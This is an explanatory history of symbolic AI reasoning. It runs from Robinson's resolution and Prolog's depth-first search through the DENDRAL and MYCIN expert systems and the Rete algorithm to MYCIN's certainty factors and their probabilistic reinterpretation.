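Before 1965, theorem-proving programs dealt with variables by trying particular cases. They relied on a theorem by the French logician Jacques Herbrand, which guarantees that if a set of general statements is contradictory, some finite set of their particular cases is also contradictory. The programs generated cases in order of complexity and tested them as they went, but the number of cases grew so fast that the programs failed on quite simple problems. Robinson remarked that one would like a benevolent and omniscient demon to supply the right cases, and an earlier program of his had relied on the mathematician at the keyboard to choose them. In *Logic Programming* he recalled that he began studying the existing methods in about 1961, thinking that a few tricks might speed them up, and came across resolution while doing so.

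Resolution operates on clauses, which consist of simple statements, some possibly negated, joined by "or". The rule "if `on(X, Y)` then `above(X, Y)`" becomes the clause "not `on(X, Y)` or `above(X, Y)`". When one clause contains a statement and another contains its negation, the program may drop both and join what remains with "or". From "rain or snow" and "not rain or wet streets", it infers "snow or wet streets". This is valid because if it isn't raining, it must be snowing by the first clause, and if it is raining, the streets must be wet by the second. When the clauses contain variables, the two statements only have to unify, and the program applies their most general unifier to what remains.

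To prove a statement, the program adds the statement's negation to the clauses and looks for a contradiction. It finds one when it derives the empty clause, for example by resolving "rain" with "not rain". Here is a resolution proof of the earlier conclusion that `block_a` is above the table.

| | Clause | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not `on(X, Y)` or `above(X, Y)` | rule |
| 2 | not `on(X, Y)` or not `above(Y, Z)` or `above(X, Z)` | rule |
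| 3 | `on(block_a, block_b)` | fact |
| 4 | `on(block_b, table)` | fact |
| 5 | not `above(block_a, table)` | denial of the conclusion |
| 6 | not `on(block_a, Y)` or not `above(Y, table)` | 5 and 2, with `X = block_a`, `Z = table` |
| 7 | not `above(block_b, table)` | 6 and 3, with `Y = block_b` |
| 8 | not `on(block_b, table)` | 7 and 1, with `X = block_b`, `Y = table` |
| 9 | empty clause | 8 and 4 |

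In step 7, unification found that `block_b` was the block that mattered, so nobody had to guess. Robinson gives an example of two clauses with a few nested function symbols, for which a program that tried particular cases in order would have had to generate more than 10⁶⁰ terms before it reached the ones that give a contradiction. Resolution needs a single step, in which unification works out those terms.

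Robinson proved that resolution is refutation complete. If a set of clauses is contradictory, a program that systematically resolves every pair of clauses, then every pair in the enlarged set, and so on, will derive the empty clause after finitely many steps. Completeness requires allowing a single step to merge several statements in the same clause if they unify. Otherwise, "`p(X)` or `p(Y)`" and "not `p(U)` or not `p(V)`" would yield only clauses with two statements, even though the original two contradict each other.

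Completeness doesn't limit how long a proof will take, and it doesn't provide a way to recognise that a statement does not follow. Robinson gave the example of two clauses from the axioms of arithmetic: zero is a number, and the successor of any number is a number. These clauses don't contradict each other, but a program looking for a contradiction will derive that one is a number, then two, then three, and never stop. Robinson's rule for deleting clauses that can play no part in a contradiction settles this example. But Alonzo Church had shown in 1936 that no method can settle every case, so a user who has waited an hour for a proof may not be able to tell whether one exists.

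### Prolog

Prolog restricts resolution to Horn clauses, named after the logician Alfred Horn. A Horn clause has at most one statement without a "not", so it is a fact, a rule with a single conclusion, or a goal to be proved. The rules in the blocks example qualify, but "every patient has a virus or an allergy" does not, because its conclusion offers two possibilities. Horn clauses can still express any computation. *The Early Years of Logic Programming* (Kowalski, 1988) describes how the idea of using them as programs emerged in 1971 and 1972. Kowalski, then a logician at Edinburgh, visited Alain Colmerauer's group in Marseille, which was working on getting computers to answer questions put in ordinary language. Colmerauer and Philippe Roussel built the first Prolog system in the summer of 1972 by adapting a theorem prover Roussel had already written.

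In Prolog, `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". This is a complete program:

```
parent(bob, carol).
parent(ann, bob).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

A user can enter the query `grandparent(P, W)` to find any grandparent and grandchild. Prolog takes the leftmost goal and searches the clauses from top to bottom for one whose conclusion unifies with it. It then replaces the goal with that clause's conditions. If no clause fits, it backtracks by returning to the most recent choice, undoing the values it has assigned since then, and trying the next clause.

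| Goals still to prove | Clause tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `grandparent(P, W)` | the rule | `X = P`, `Z = W`; the goals become `parent(P, Y)`, `parent(Y, W)` |
| `parent(P, Y)`, `parent(Y, W)` | `parent(bob, carol)` | `P = bob`, `Y = carol` |
| `parent(carol, W)` | `parent(bob, carol)` | fails, since `carol` and `bob` differ |
| `parent(carol, W)` | `parent(ann, bob)` | fails; Prolog backtracks and frees `P` and `Y` |
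| `parent(P, Y)`, `parent(Y, W)` | `parent(ann, bob)` | `P = ann`, `Y = bob` |
| `parent(bob, W)` | `parent(bob, carol)` | `W = carol` |
| none | | answer: `P = ann`, `W = carol` |

If the user asks for another answer, Prolog backtracks again, finds that the one remaining fact doesn't fit, and reports that there are no more. The same rule also answers other questions. `grandparent(ann, W)` lists Ann's grandchildren, `grandparent(P, carol)` lists Carol's grandparents, and `grandparent(ann, carol)` checks one pair. This works because unification carries values in both directions. In most other languages, each query would need its own procedure.

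Following one line of reasoning to its end before starting another is called depth-first search. It needs little memory, because the program stores only the current line and the choices still open along it. The price is that Prolog loses the completeness of resolution. Suppose a programmer adds two rules for ancestors:

```
ancestor(X, Z) :- ancestor(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
ancestor(X, Z) :- parent(X, Z).
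```

Both rules are true, and together they define ancestors correctly. But to prove `ancestor(ann, W)`, Prolog tries the upper rule first, and the new leftmost goal is `ancestor(ann, Y)`. It tries the upper rule on that goal too, gets another goal of the same form, and continues until it runs out of memory. If the programmer swaps the two rules, Prolog finds Bob, then Carol, and goes into the endless loop only when the user asks for a third answer. To get a program that finds both and then stops, the programmer also has to rewrite the recursive rule so that it looks for a parent first:

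```
ancestor(X, Z) :- parent(X, Z).
ancestor(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), ancestor(Y, Z).
```

All three versions define the same relation, so a reader can't tell them apart by meaning alone. A breadth-first search would find Bob and Carol with any of them, but would have to store every open line of reasoning at once. Kowalski, who had worked on heuristic search, at first found Prolog's strategy hard to accept. He came to appreciate it only around 1976, as a balance between a fairly primitive theorem prover and a very high-level programming language.

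Prolog also departs from logic in its treatment of "not". Horn clauses cannot state that something is false, so Prolog treats a statement as false when every attempt to prove it fails. When queried, the program above reports that Carol has no children only because no fact mentions any. This is reasonable for an airline timetable, where the list is complete, but risky for a medical record, which may have gaps.

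### Why general theorem provers disappointed

Resolution at first looked like a basis for much of AI. In 1969 Cordell Green at Stanford completed QA3, a program that used it to answer questions. Green's main device was to make the proof itself produce the answer (Kowalski, *History of Logic Programming*, 2014). To find the capital of the United States, QA3 started from the clause "not `capital(X, usa)` or `answer(X)`" and resolved it with the fact `capital(washington, usa)`, which left `answer(washington)`. Green used the same method to plan a robot's actions, solve puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi and write short computer programs.

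QA3 did well on small problems, but its method scaled badly. Resolution lets a program combine any two clauses that fit together, whether or not the result is relevant to the question. Suppose a user wants to know whether Lyon is in Europe, and the program has the rule that if `X` is in `Y` and `Y` is in `Z`, then `X` is in `Z`. The program can resolve this rule with a copy of itself to get a correct but unhelpful rule with three conditions, then one with four, and so on without end.

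The early methods also repeated work. If a goal has *n* conditions, each handled by a separate rule, resolution can remove them in any order and reach the same clause. That gives *n*! derivations of one clause, or 120 for five conditions and 3,628,800 for ten. Robinson warned in 1965 that implementing his theorem directly would be very inefficient, and proposed several ways to discard useless clauses. Green admitted that users had to understand technical settings, such as limits on the depth of terms, to change QA3's strategy, and had to rewrite parts of the program in LISP to change it radically.

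By the early 1970s several researchers had partly fixed this with versions of resolution that select one condition at a time and so avoid the *n*! repetitions. Roussel based his prover on one of these, SL-resolution, by Kowalski and Donald Kuehner. Kowalski thought that most of Green's examples could have been rerun with much greater success, though he doesn't describe anyone doing so. By then most American researchers had given up on resolution.

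### Planner and the procedural reply

The opposition was centred on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its most influential statement was Terry Winograd's 1971 thesis on his blocks program. "Our heads don't contain neat sets of logical axioms", he wrote, arguing that people have a large stock of heuristics and procedures instead. He compared a general theorem prover to someone groping in the dark through every available fact, with no idea of the subject.

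Winograd's program used part of Planner, a language designed by Carl Hewitt, also at MIT. Hewitt (1969), in *PLANNER*, made deduction subordinate to a control structure in order to make the language efficient. In Planner a programmer doesn't simply state that "A if B" and leave the rest to a theorem prover. The statement can become any of four procedures, and the programmer chooses which to write:

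- to show A, show B
- to show that B is false, show that A is false
- on learning B, record A
- on learning that A is false, record that B is false

A programmer who expects many questions and few moves might have the program record `above` facts whenever a block moves. If there are many moves and few questions, working out those facts on request would take less computation. The programmer can also attach advice about which procedures to try first for a particular goal. Because Planner can withdraw statements when the world changes, it offered a practical way around the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged.

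Kowalski answered that a Horn clause is already a procedure. Prolog treats "A if B and C" as an instruction to show A by showing B and then C, which is the first of Planner's four readings, and the clause is still a statement that can be judged true or false. He also thought Planner was a weaker language. Its pattern matcher was more complicated than full unification but could do less, and Planner relied on LISP for much ordinary programming. Colmerauer remarked that no one would try to define how to join two lists in pure Planner, while Prolog needs only two clauses to do it.

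Kowalski summed up his position as "Algorithm = Logic + Control". The logic determines which answers are correct, and the control determines how the program looks for them. For example, by one correct definition, a list is the sorted version of another if it contains the same items and they are in order. Running this definition directly, Prolog generates rearrangements one at a time and tests each, which can take 3,628,800 attempts for ten items. A different control strategy would check the order while building each rearrangement and give up at the first item out of place. A different logic would define sorting as taking one item, dividing the others into smaller and larger ones, sorting each group the same way and joining the results. That definition needs about 24 comparisons on average for ten items in random order.

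Patrick Hayes, Kowalski's closest friend at Edinburgh, had already argued there that computation is controlled deduction, and felt that Kowalski was taking credit for the idea. Hayes wanted to leave the logical description alone and improve only the control, while Kowalski wanted to be free to change both. Prolog's control is fixed, so its programmers can only rewrite the logic, as with the ancestor rules.

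The evidence favours Winograd and Hewitt on the practical question. Uniform theorem provers without guidance failed as a general basis for AI, and Prolog works because its programmers choose and order their clauses with its search in mind. Many also use the cut, an operator that stops Prolog from backtracking, so readers have to follow the execution to understand the program. The evidence against logic as a way of representing knowledge is much weaker. Some early failures came from repetitions that later methods removed, and Prolog showed that one set of clauses could be both a description and a working program. Prolog became popular among European researchers, and Japan's Fifth Generation project later built its plans around logic programming, while most Americans stayed with LISP.

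Researchers never settled whether all computation can be treated as deduction. In 1988 Kowalski wrote that of all the early discoveries he most valued the one that computation "could be subsumed by deduction". Hewitt (2009), in *Middle History of Logic Programming*, denied that this holds for computation in general. His main counterexample was a network of computers that exchange messages. The result can depend on which message arrives first, and no one can deduce the order of arrival from the information the computers held beforehand. This objection is serious for a general theory of computing, but it matters much less for a program that answers questions from a fixed set of facts on a single machine.

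## How does a rule-based expert system reach a conclusion?

Prolog programmers have to arrange their clauses to suit the way Prolog searches, but the expert systems built at Stanford in the 1970s let a doctor or a chemist add knowledge one rule at a time, mostly without thinking about search. Feigenbaum's group arrived at this design gradually while building DENDRAL, a program that infers a molecule's structure from laboratory measurements.

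### How DENDRAL narrowed its search

DENDRAL's main evidence is a mass spectrum. A mass spectrometer fires electrons at a sample, which breaks the molecules into fragments, and records how common the fragments of each mass are. Chemical theory can roughly predict the fragments from the structure, but nobody can reverse the calculation to get the structure from the fragments.

One way around this is to generate possible structures and test them. DENDRAL's generator, based on an algorithm of Lederberg's, could list every arrangement of a given set of atoms exactly once. The program's Predictor then calculated the spectrum each candidate should produce and compared it with the measured one. Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg explain in *On Generality and Problem Solving* that this failed because the generator produced too many candidates and each test took too much computing. Leucine, an amino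 acid with only 22 atoms, has about 10,000 possible arrangements, of which 3,275 are chemically plausible.

The team tried running the Predictor on half-built structures so that the program could abandon bad ones early. This failed, partly because it took too much computation and partly because the theory was most informative about the ends of a molecule, while the generator built outwards from the middle.

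Reading the spectrum before generating anything worked much better. The team asked specialists how they interpreted spectra and wrote their answers as rules. One rule recognises ketones, molecules in which a carbon atom with a double bond to an oxygen atom sits between two other groups of atoms. The carbon and oxygen together have a mass of 28. A ketone tends to break on either side of this pair, so the spectrum should contain two fragments, each made of the pair and one of the groups. Their masses add up to the mass of the whole molecule plus 28, because the pair counts twice. The rule requires two peaks with this sum, at least one of them high, and a high peak 28 units below each.

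Butanone, for example, has a mass of 72. The fragments have masses of 43 and 57, which add up to 100, and the peaks 28 units below them are at 15 and 29. These are the masses of a methyl group and an ethyl group, each with only one possible structure. Eleven structures share butanone's formula, but the program generated only one after applying the rule. For the larger ketone 3-nonanone, it generated 7 candidates out of 1,936, and the Predictor ranked the right one first. In all twelve ketone tests that Feigenbaum and his co-authors list, the right structure came first or tied for first.

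The team then wrote similar rules for amines, which contain nitrogen and have far more possible structures. The program starts with 31 possible arrangements of the atoms around the nitrogen and eliminates each one that conflicts with the data. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Interpretation of Low-Resolution Mass Spectra*, by Buchs, Delfino and colleagues, reports a test on 91 amine spectra in which the right answer was always among those the program returned. One of the compounds, tri-n-hexylamine, has 2,156,010 possible structures. The mass spectrum reduced these to 240, and a second measurement, of how many methyl groups the molecule contains, left only the correct one. Feigenbaum and his colleagues estimated that such specialised rules could solve amine problems up to 30,000 times faster than the program's most general methods. They admitted that in most of chemistry,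 where they had not written such rules, the program performed like a novice or worse.

DENDRAL never became a standard tool. In *DENDRAL* (1993), a retrospective by the project's leaders, Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues say it had quite a limited effect on the practice of organic chemistry. If the program left only a few candidate structures, a chemist could probably have solved the problem unaided, and if it left a thousand, the problem was still unsolved. They also ran the program on the evidence in about a dozen published papers. It often found other structures that fitted the evidence, but in all but one case further data showed that the chemist had chosen the right one.

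### Knowledge base, working memory and inference engine

A production rule is an if-then statement whose conditions a program compares with known facts, and whose action adds or changes facts. DENDRAL's early versions expressed much of their chemistry as ordinary program code, which was hard to change, so the team rewrote much of the program's knowledge as production rules. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, Feigenbaum took the idea from conversations with Newell in the 1960s. Newell had seen the computer scientist Robert Floyd use such rules to describe programming languages, and wanted to use them to model human thought.

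A rule-based expert system has three parts: a knowledge base of rules about the subject, a working memory of facts about the current case, and an inference engine that selects and applies the rules. In a medical program, the knowledge base is the same for every patient, while the working memory starts almost empty and fills up during the consultation. The engine contains no medical knowledge, so experts can correct a rule without changing the engine's code.

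Many engines work in a cycle. *Rete* (Forgy, 1982) describes the cycle in OPS5, a language Forgy developed at Carnegie-Mellon for writing rule-based programs.

1. Match: find every rule whose conditions the working memory satisfies. The satisfied rules, each with the facts that satisfy it, form the conflict set.
2. Select: choose one member of the conflict set, or stop if there are none.
3. Act: carry out the chosen rule's action, which may add, change or delete facts. Return to step 1.

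Choosing among the matching rules is called conflict resolution, and most systems combine a few simple strategies. The engine usually does not apply a rule again to exactly the same facts, since this could create an endless loop. Under recency, it chooses the rule that matches the newest facts, which keeps the program on its current line of reasoning. Under specificity, it chooses the rule with the most detailed conditions. Suppose a shop's program has the rules "if an order is late, send an apology" and "if an order is late and the customer has complained before, telephone the customer". A late order from someone who has complained before matches both rules. Specificity selects the second, so the first does not need to list its exceptions.

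The order in which rules fire matters most when rules delete or change facts, since firing one rule can remove the conditions for another. If rules only add facts, and the program continues until no rule can fire, every order leads to the same facts.

### Forward and backward chaining

Here is a knowledge base of four rules. The letters stand for any statements at all.

- if A and B, then C
- if C and D, then E
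- if F, then D
- if G, then H

Suppose A, B, F and G are true, and the user wants to know whether E is. Forward chaining starts from the facts and derives whatever follows. The table shows the cycle with recency as the strategy, assuming the facts entered working memory in alphabetical order.

| Cycle | Rules in the conflict set | Rule that fires | New fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B → C; F → D; G → H | G → H, because G is the newest fact | H |
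| 2 | A and B → C; F → D | F → D, because F is newer than A and B | D |
| 3 | A and B → C | A and B → C | C |
| 4 | C and D → E | C and D → E | E |

All four rules fire, including the one for H, which has nothing to do with the question.

Backward chaining starts from the goal. The only rule that concludes E needs C and D, so these become subgoals. To establish C, the engine finds the rule that needs A and B. No rule concludes A or B, so the engine looks them up or asks the user, and then records C. To establish D, it needs F, so it asks for F. With C and D established, it concludes E. It never looks at G or at the rule for H.

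With four rules the difference is one wasted step, but a large knowledge base may contain hundreds of rules irrelevant to the user's question. With backward chaining, people also don't have to supply facts the program won't use, which matters when finding each fact requires a laboratory test or takes up a busy person's time. Forward chaining is better when the facts are already available and no particular statement needs proving. XCON, which worked out how to assemble a customer's computer from the parts on the order, used forward chaining for this reason.

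### How MYCIN used its rules

MYCIN, the Stanford program that diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended drugs, mainly chained backwards. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* gives two reasons. DENDRAL could start from the mass spectrum, but MYCIN had no comparable piece of evidence about a patient. The designers also didn't want doctors to have to learn a special language for entering everything they knew. If the program asked the questions, doctors could usually answer in a word.

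The program had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. RULE037 is typical.

- If the identity of the organism is not known with certainty,
- and its Gram stain is negative,
- and it is shaped like a rod,
- and it grows in the presence of oxygen,
- then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*.

The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number between -1 and 1 that measures how strongly the evidence supports or opposes the conclusion. MYCIN stored the rule as a LISP list and produced the English version by filling in short templates, such as "the identity of" followed by the name of an organism.

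MYCIN was the doctoral work of Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student. His *Details of the Consultation System* explains that a whole consultation consisted of an attempt to apply one rule, RULE092. In outline, the rule is that if some organism requires treatment, and the program has also considered organisms that the laboratory has not found, then it should list the drugs that might work and choose the best. MYCIN reasoned backwards to apply this rule.

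1. It had to establish whether any organism required treatment. By RULE090, an organism requires treatment if it is associated with significant disease.
2. MYCIN had no organisms on record yet, so it asked the doctor whether there were any, and applied RULE090 to each.
3. Five rules could help to decide whether an organism was significant. By RULE038, for example, an organism from a part of the body that is normally sterile probably is.
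4. This required the place in the body that the sample came from. No rule could infer it, so MYCIN asked the doctor.

Two procedures, MONITOR and FINDOUT, worked towards a conclusion by calling each other. MONITOR checked the conditions of a rule and called FINDOUT whenever a condition depended on an unknown value. For a laboratory result, FINDOUT asked the doctor first and used rules only if the doctor didn't know. For something that even a doctor has to infer, such as whether an organism had merely contaminated the sample, FINDOUT tried the rules first and asked only if they failed. To try a rule, it called MONITOR again.

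When MONITOR found a false condition, it dropped the rule without checking the remaining conditions. Rule writers therefore put the most commonly used conditions first so that the system asked fewer questions. The system filed each new rule under the value it could help establish, and FINDOUT used it from then on without the writer having to connect it to other rules.

Like MYCIN, Prolog chains backwards, but it stops at the first rule that succeeds unless it has to backtrack. MYCIN tried every rule that bore on a value, because its conclusions were uncertain and each rule could add evidence for or against them. It therefore didn't need conflict resolution to choose between rules. The order of the rules still affected the order of the questions, which often seemed unfocused. The team later added meta-rules, which are rules about which other rules to try first.

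MYCIN identified organisms by choosing from a fixed list of bacteria that its developers had entered, so it could not suggest one that was missing. If a doctor typed a name it didn't recognise, it looked for a synonym, then for a spelling mistake, and then displayed examples of acceptable answers. DENDRAL could propose a molecule that nobody had described, because its generator built structures from atoms. Newell observed in a foreword to the MYCIN team's book that MYCIN's search was so limited that one could view the program purely as a body of knowledge. Choosing from a list avoids combinatorial explosion, but it works only when people can list the possible answers in advance.

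MYCIN did not rely purely on backward chaining. Doctors complained that its questions came in an unfamiliar order, so the team had the program ask some standard ones at the start, a few of which turned out to be unnecessary. Some rules ran forwards. For example, once a doctor had identified an organism, MYCIN immediately filled in its shape and Gram stain so that it would not ask for them. Rules alone never fully handled the choice of drugs. The first version used ordinary LISP code, which the program could not explain, and in a later version an algorithm proposed treatments and rules evaluated them.

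### Answers to "why" and "how"

The team thought that doctors would reject a program that announced conclusions without justifying them. At any question, the doctor could therefore type WHY or HOW. The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* records a session from 1978 about a real Stanford patient, a 34-year-old man with meningitis. (His doctors did not use MYCIN to choose his treatment.)

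MYCIN's thirty-fifth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the user typed WHY. The program displayed RULE545, the rule it was testing, with a message that the answer would help determine which organisms might be the cause. It had already established five of the rule's conditions: the infection was meningitis, the laboratory had seen no organisms in the stained sample, the infection was bacterial, the patient had not had neurosurgery, and he was more than ten days old. If he had also caught the infection in hospital, the rule would provide evidence for *E. coli* (0.75) and weaker evidence for several other bacteria.

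The user then asked how MYCIN had established that the infection was bacterial, and it listed seven rules with the strength of the evidence from each. When the user asked how it had determined that the patient was more than ten days old, it cited the answer to the second question, which gave the patient's age. A few questions later the user typed WHY twice in a row. The first reply gave the rule that had prompted the question, and the second gave RULE092, which needed the first rule's conclusion. MYCIN finally recommended the antibiotics ampicillin and gentamicin to cover four likely bacteria.

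The system needed little extra machinery to produce these answers. Backward chaining leaves a chain of unfinished goals, each needed for the one above it. The system answers WHY by moving up this chain, and HOW by looking down at the rules and answers that have already settled a point. The explanations are accurate because they come from the same rules that drive the program.

But the explanations can only be as deep as the rules. RULE545 gives no reason why hospital infections are more often due to *E. coli*, or why the patient's age matters. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that rules like MYCIN's compress a model of disease into links between data and conclusions, and that the program lacks this model, which is needed to justify the rules. The team partly made up for this by letting rule writers attach a written justification and references, which MYCIN could print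 but not reason with. A doctor could check which rules the program had followed, but needed outside knowledge to judge whether they were right.

### Shells: the same engine with different rules

The MYCIN team turned the parts of the program that did not depend on medicine into a separate program, EMYCIN, short for "empty" or "essential" MYCIN. It was one of the first expert-system shells, programs that supply everything except the knowledge. PUFF, the program that interprets breathing tests, used MYCIN's engine with different knowledge. Other groups used EMYCIN to build SACON, which advised engineers on analysing the strength of structures, and CLOT, which diagnosed bleeding disorders.

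To build a system with EMYCIN, an author had to supply the kinds of object the program would reason about (such as patients and cultures), their attributes (such as age or site), and the rules. EMYCIN already contained the backward chaining, the certainty factors, the procedure for asking questions, and the WHY and HOW explanations. According to *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine*, the main change from MYCIN was the intended audience. The dialogue with users stayed much the same, and most of the new work went into helping people build systems.

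Systems built with a shell also inherit its assumptions. Van Melle, Scott and colleagues describe EMYCIN in *The Emycin Manual* as a tool for building one class of program, the rule-based consultant, which asks a client about a case and then gives advice. A task such as assembling a computer from parts fits this pattern poorly because the program must build a solution step by step and may have to change what it has already recorded. Programs for such tasks tended to use forward-chaining languages such as OPS5, which had a difficulty that MYCIN largely avoided.

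### The Rete algorithm

A backward-chaining program considers only the rules that could establish its current goal, but a forward-chaining program must determine in every cycle which of all its rules the working memory satisfies. The simplest method compares every condition with every fact. With 1,000 rules of three conditions each and 500 facts, this takes 1.5 million comparisons per cycle. The program must then check which combinations of facts are consistent with one another. If 50 facts fit each condition of one rule, there are 125,000 combinations for that rule. Forgy reports that some systems spent more than nine-tenths of their running time on matching.

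Most of this work is repetition, because firing a rule typically changes only a few facts and leaves the other matches as they were. Forgy's algorithm, Rete (Latin for "net"), stores the matches between cycles and processes only the changes. It also takes advantage of conditions that many rules share. Forgy's example uses two rules for simplifying algebraic expressions, which amount to the following:

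- If the goal is to simplify expression *N*, and *N* has the form 0 + *x*, replace *N* by *x*.
- If the goal is to simplify expression *N*, and *N* has the form 0 × *x*, replace *N* by 0.

Before the program runs, a compiler turns the rules into a network of tests. Each rule needs five tests on individual facts: whether the fact is a goal, whether the goal is to simplify, whether the fact is an expression, whether its first term is 0, and whether its operator matches the rule's. The two rules differ only in the operator, so the network shares the other four tests and needs six instead of ten. After these tests, each rule has a join, which combines a goal with an expression if both refer to the same *N*.

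Suppose the program adds the fact that the goal is to simplify `expr17`. The fact passes the two tests for goals and reaches both joins. No expression has arrived yet, so each join stores the goal. The program then adds the fact that `expr17` is 0 × *y*. This fact fails the plus-sign test but passes the multiplication-sign test and reaches the join of the multiplication rule. The stored goal refers to the same expression, so the join combines the two facts, and the rule enters the conflict set. The program has not had to search its other facts or rules. If it later deletes the goal, it sends the deletion through the same tests, which removes the stored copies and takes the rule out of the conflict set.

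This speed requires extra memory. A rule with several conditions has a chain of joins, and each join stores every partial match that reaches it. Forgy showed that, with *W* facts and *C* conditions in a rule, the number of stored matches grows as *W*ᶜ in the worst case and doesn't depend on *W* in the best case.

The order of a rule's conditions can greatly affect how many partial matches the engine stores. Temple University's *The RETE Algorithm* gives the example of a rule with four conditions that each accept any of seven items, followed by a fifth that names the four items wanted. The joins store 49 pairs, 343 triples and 2,401 quadruples before they reach the fifth condition, which rules out all but one, and the network holds 2,823 entries in total. If the fifth condition comes first, each join stores a single match and the total falls to 33. The rule means the same thing in either order,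 so people who write large forward-chaining systems need to know how the engine works, as Prolog programmers do.

Adding rules can also slow the program down. In Forgy's analysis, the time for one firing grows with the logarithm of the number of rules in the best case and in direct proportion to it in the worst. Researchers later measured proportional growth in systems with more than 100,000 rules, and had to extend the algorithm to remove most of the increase. Forgy also warned against using Rete when most of the data changes in every cycle, as it might in a program that reads hundreds of sensors every second. The program would spend its time storing and deleting matches that it never reuses.

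## How did rule-based systems handle uncertainty, and why was their method abandoned?

DENDRAL's rules either applied or did not, but medical knowledge is rarely so definite. The specialists who supplied MYCIN's rules would say that some observations "suggest" an organism, and several rules might support different conclusions. MYCIN therefore needed a number for the strength of each rule and a way to combine the numbers. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, recall that the team first turned to probability, which most diagnostic programs already used.

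### Why not probability?

Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a disease from how common each disease is and how often the patient's combination of findings occurs with each one. Ten yes-or-no findings can combine in 1,024 ways, so a complete description needs 1,023 probabilities for every disease, and twenty findings need more than a million. Hospitals had far too few records to estimate these probabilities.

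The usual shortcut, often called simple Bayes, assumes that findings are conditionally independent given the disease, meaning that once the disease is known, one finding gives no further information about another. Ten findings then need only ten probabilities per disease. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) reports that several such programs diagnosed more accurately than experienced physicians. But these programs covered small areas of medicine, and one group of investigators found that accuracy fell significantly as they added findings, because the assumption was false.

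The specialists raised a different objection. If the probability of a hypothesis is 0.7, the probability that it is false must be 0.3. Shortliffe and Buchanan reported in 1975 that an expert agreed that a certain stain, shape and growth pattern supported streptococcus with a strength of 0.7, but not that the same findings supported its absence with a strength of 0.3. The expert saw the findings only as evidence for streptococcus.

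This is reasonable if the 0.7 measures how much the findings should change a doctor's belief. Probability theory can express that too, since findings that raise the probability of a conclusion lower the probability of its opposite. The designers instead built a separate scheme based on changes in belief.

### Certainty factors

P(*h*) is the probability of a hypothesis *h* before the evidence *e* is considered, and P(*h*|*e*) is its probability afterwards. Shortliffe and Buchanan defined two measures, each between 0 and 1.

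- If the evidence raises the probability, the measure of belief is MB = (P(*h*|*e*) − P(*h*)) / (1 − P(*h*)), and the measure of disbelief, MD, is 0.
- If the evidence lowers it, MD = (P(*h*) − P(*h*|*e*)) / P(*h*), and MB is 0.

The certainty factor is MB − MD. Evidence that raises a probability from 0.4 to 0.7 removes 0.3 of the 0.6 doubt, so its certainty factor is 0.5. Evidence that lowers the probability from 0.4 to 0.1 has a certainty factor of −0.75. In practice, experts mostly supplied certainty factors directly, without estimating probabilities.

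When two rules with certainty factors *x* and *y* bear on the same hypothesis, the program combines them as follows.

| Signs | Combined certainty factor |
|---|---|
| both positive | *x* + *y* − *xy* |
| both negative | *x* + *y* + *xy* |
| one of each | (*x* + *y*) / (1 − the smaller of the two sizes, ignoring signs) |

If two rules support an organism with certainty factors of 0.6 and 0.5, they combine to give 0.6 + 0.5 − (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.8. A third rule, with −0.3, brings this to (0.8 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.71. The program gets the same answer whatever order it applies the rules in.

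Bill van Melle devised the formula for mixed signs in about 1977. Before that, MYCIN added up the evidence for and against separately and subtracted one total from the other, which would have given 0.5 here. With eight or nine supporting rules, the total in favour could reach 0.999, and one opposing rule of 0.8 then cut the result to 0.199. MYCIN ignored anything at or below 0.2, so a single opposing rule could cancel all the supporting ones. The new formula gives about 0.99 in the same case.

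Conditions can also be uncertain. For conditions joined by "and", MYCIN multiplied the lowest of their certainty factors by the rule's own. RULE037 concludes with a strength of 0.8 that an organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. If the Gram stain is certain and the rod shape has a certainty factor of 0.6, the conclusion gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The 0.2 threshold kept MYCIN from asking a string of questions to reach a negligible conclusion.

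### The probabilities underneath

The scheme turned out to be much closer to probability than its designers had intended. In *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, first published in 1976, Barclay Adams used ordinary probability theory to derive the formulas for combining evidence that all supports or all opposes a hypothesis, by assuming that the pieces of evidence were independent. This assumption restricts the numbers an expert may choose, but nobody had told the experts this. If a hypothesis starts with a probability of 1/11 and one piece of evidence has a measure of belief of 0.7, a second independent piece can't have a measure above about 0.04, or the combined probability would exceed 1.

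Adams also showed that certainty factors could rank hypotheses wrongly. If evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9 and of another from 0.2 to 0.8, the first is still more probable, but its certainty factor is 0.5 and the other's is 0.75. MYCIN used certainty factors to decide which organisms to treat.

Ten years later, David Heckerman found a more exact connection between certainty factors and probability. His *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1986) first showed that the original definition contradicted the designers' requirement that the order of evidence shouldn't matter. Starting from a probability of 0.4, applying a certainty factor of 0.7 and then one of −0.5 gives 0.41, while the opposite order gives 0.76. He therefore dropped the definition, kept the requirements, and looked for probabilistic quantities that met them.

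One such quantity comes from the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more common the evidence is when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. A finding present in 50 per cent of patients with a disease and 20 per cent of other patients has a ratio of 2.5. By Bayes' theorem, multiplying the odds of the disease by this ratio gives the new odds. A positive certainty factor *x* corresponds to a ratio of 1 / (1 − *x*), and a negative one to 1 + *x*.

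| Evidence | Certainty factor | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| first rule | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| second rule | 0.5 | 2 |
| both | 0.8 | 2.5 × 2 = 5 |
| third rule | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| all three | about 0.71 | 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 |

When several rules bear on the same hypothesis, combining their certainty factors by MYCIN's revised formulas is the same calculation as multiplying likelihood ratios. MYCIN's formulas for chains of rules and for "and" are approximations at best.

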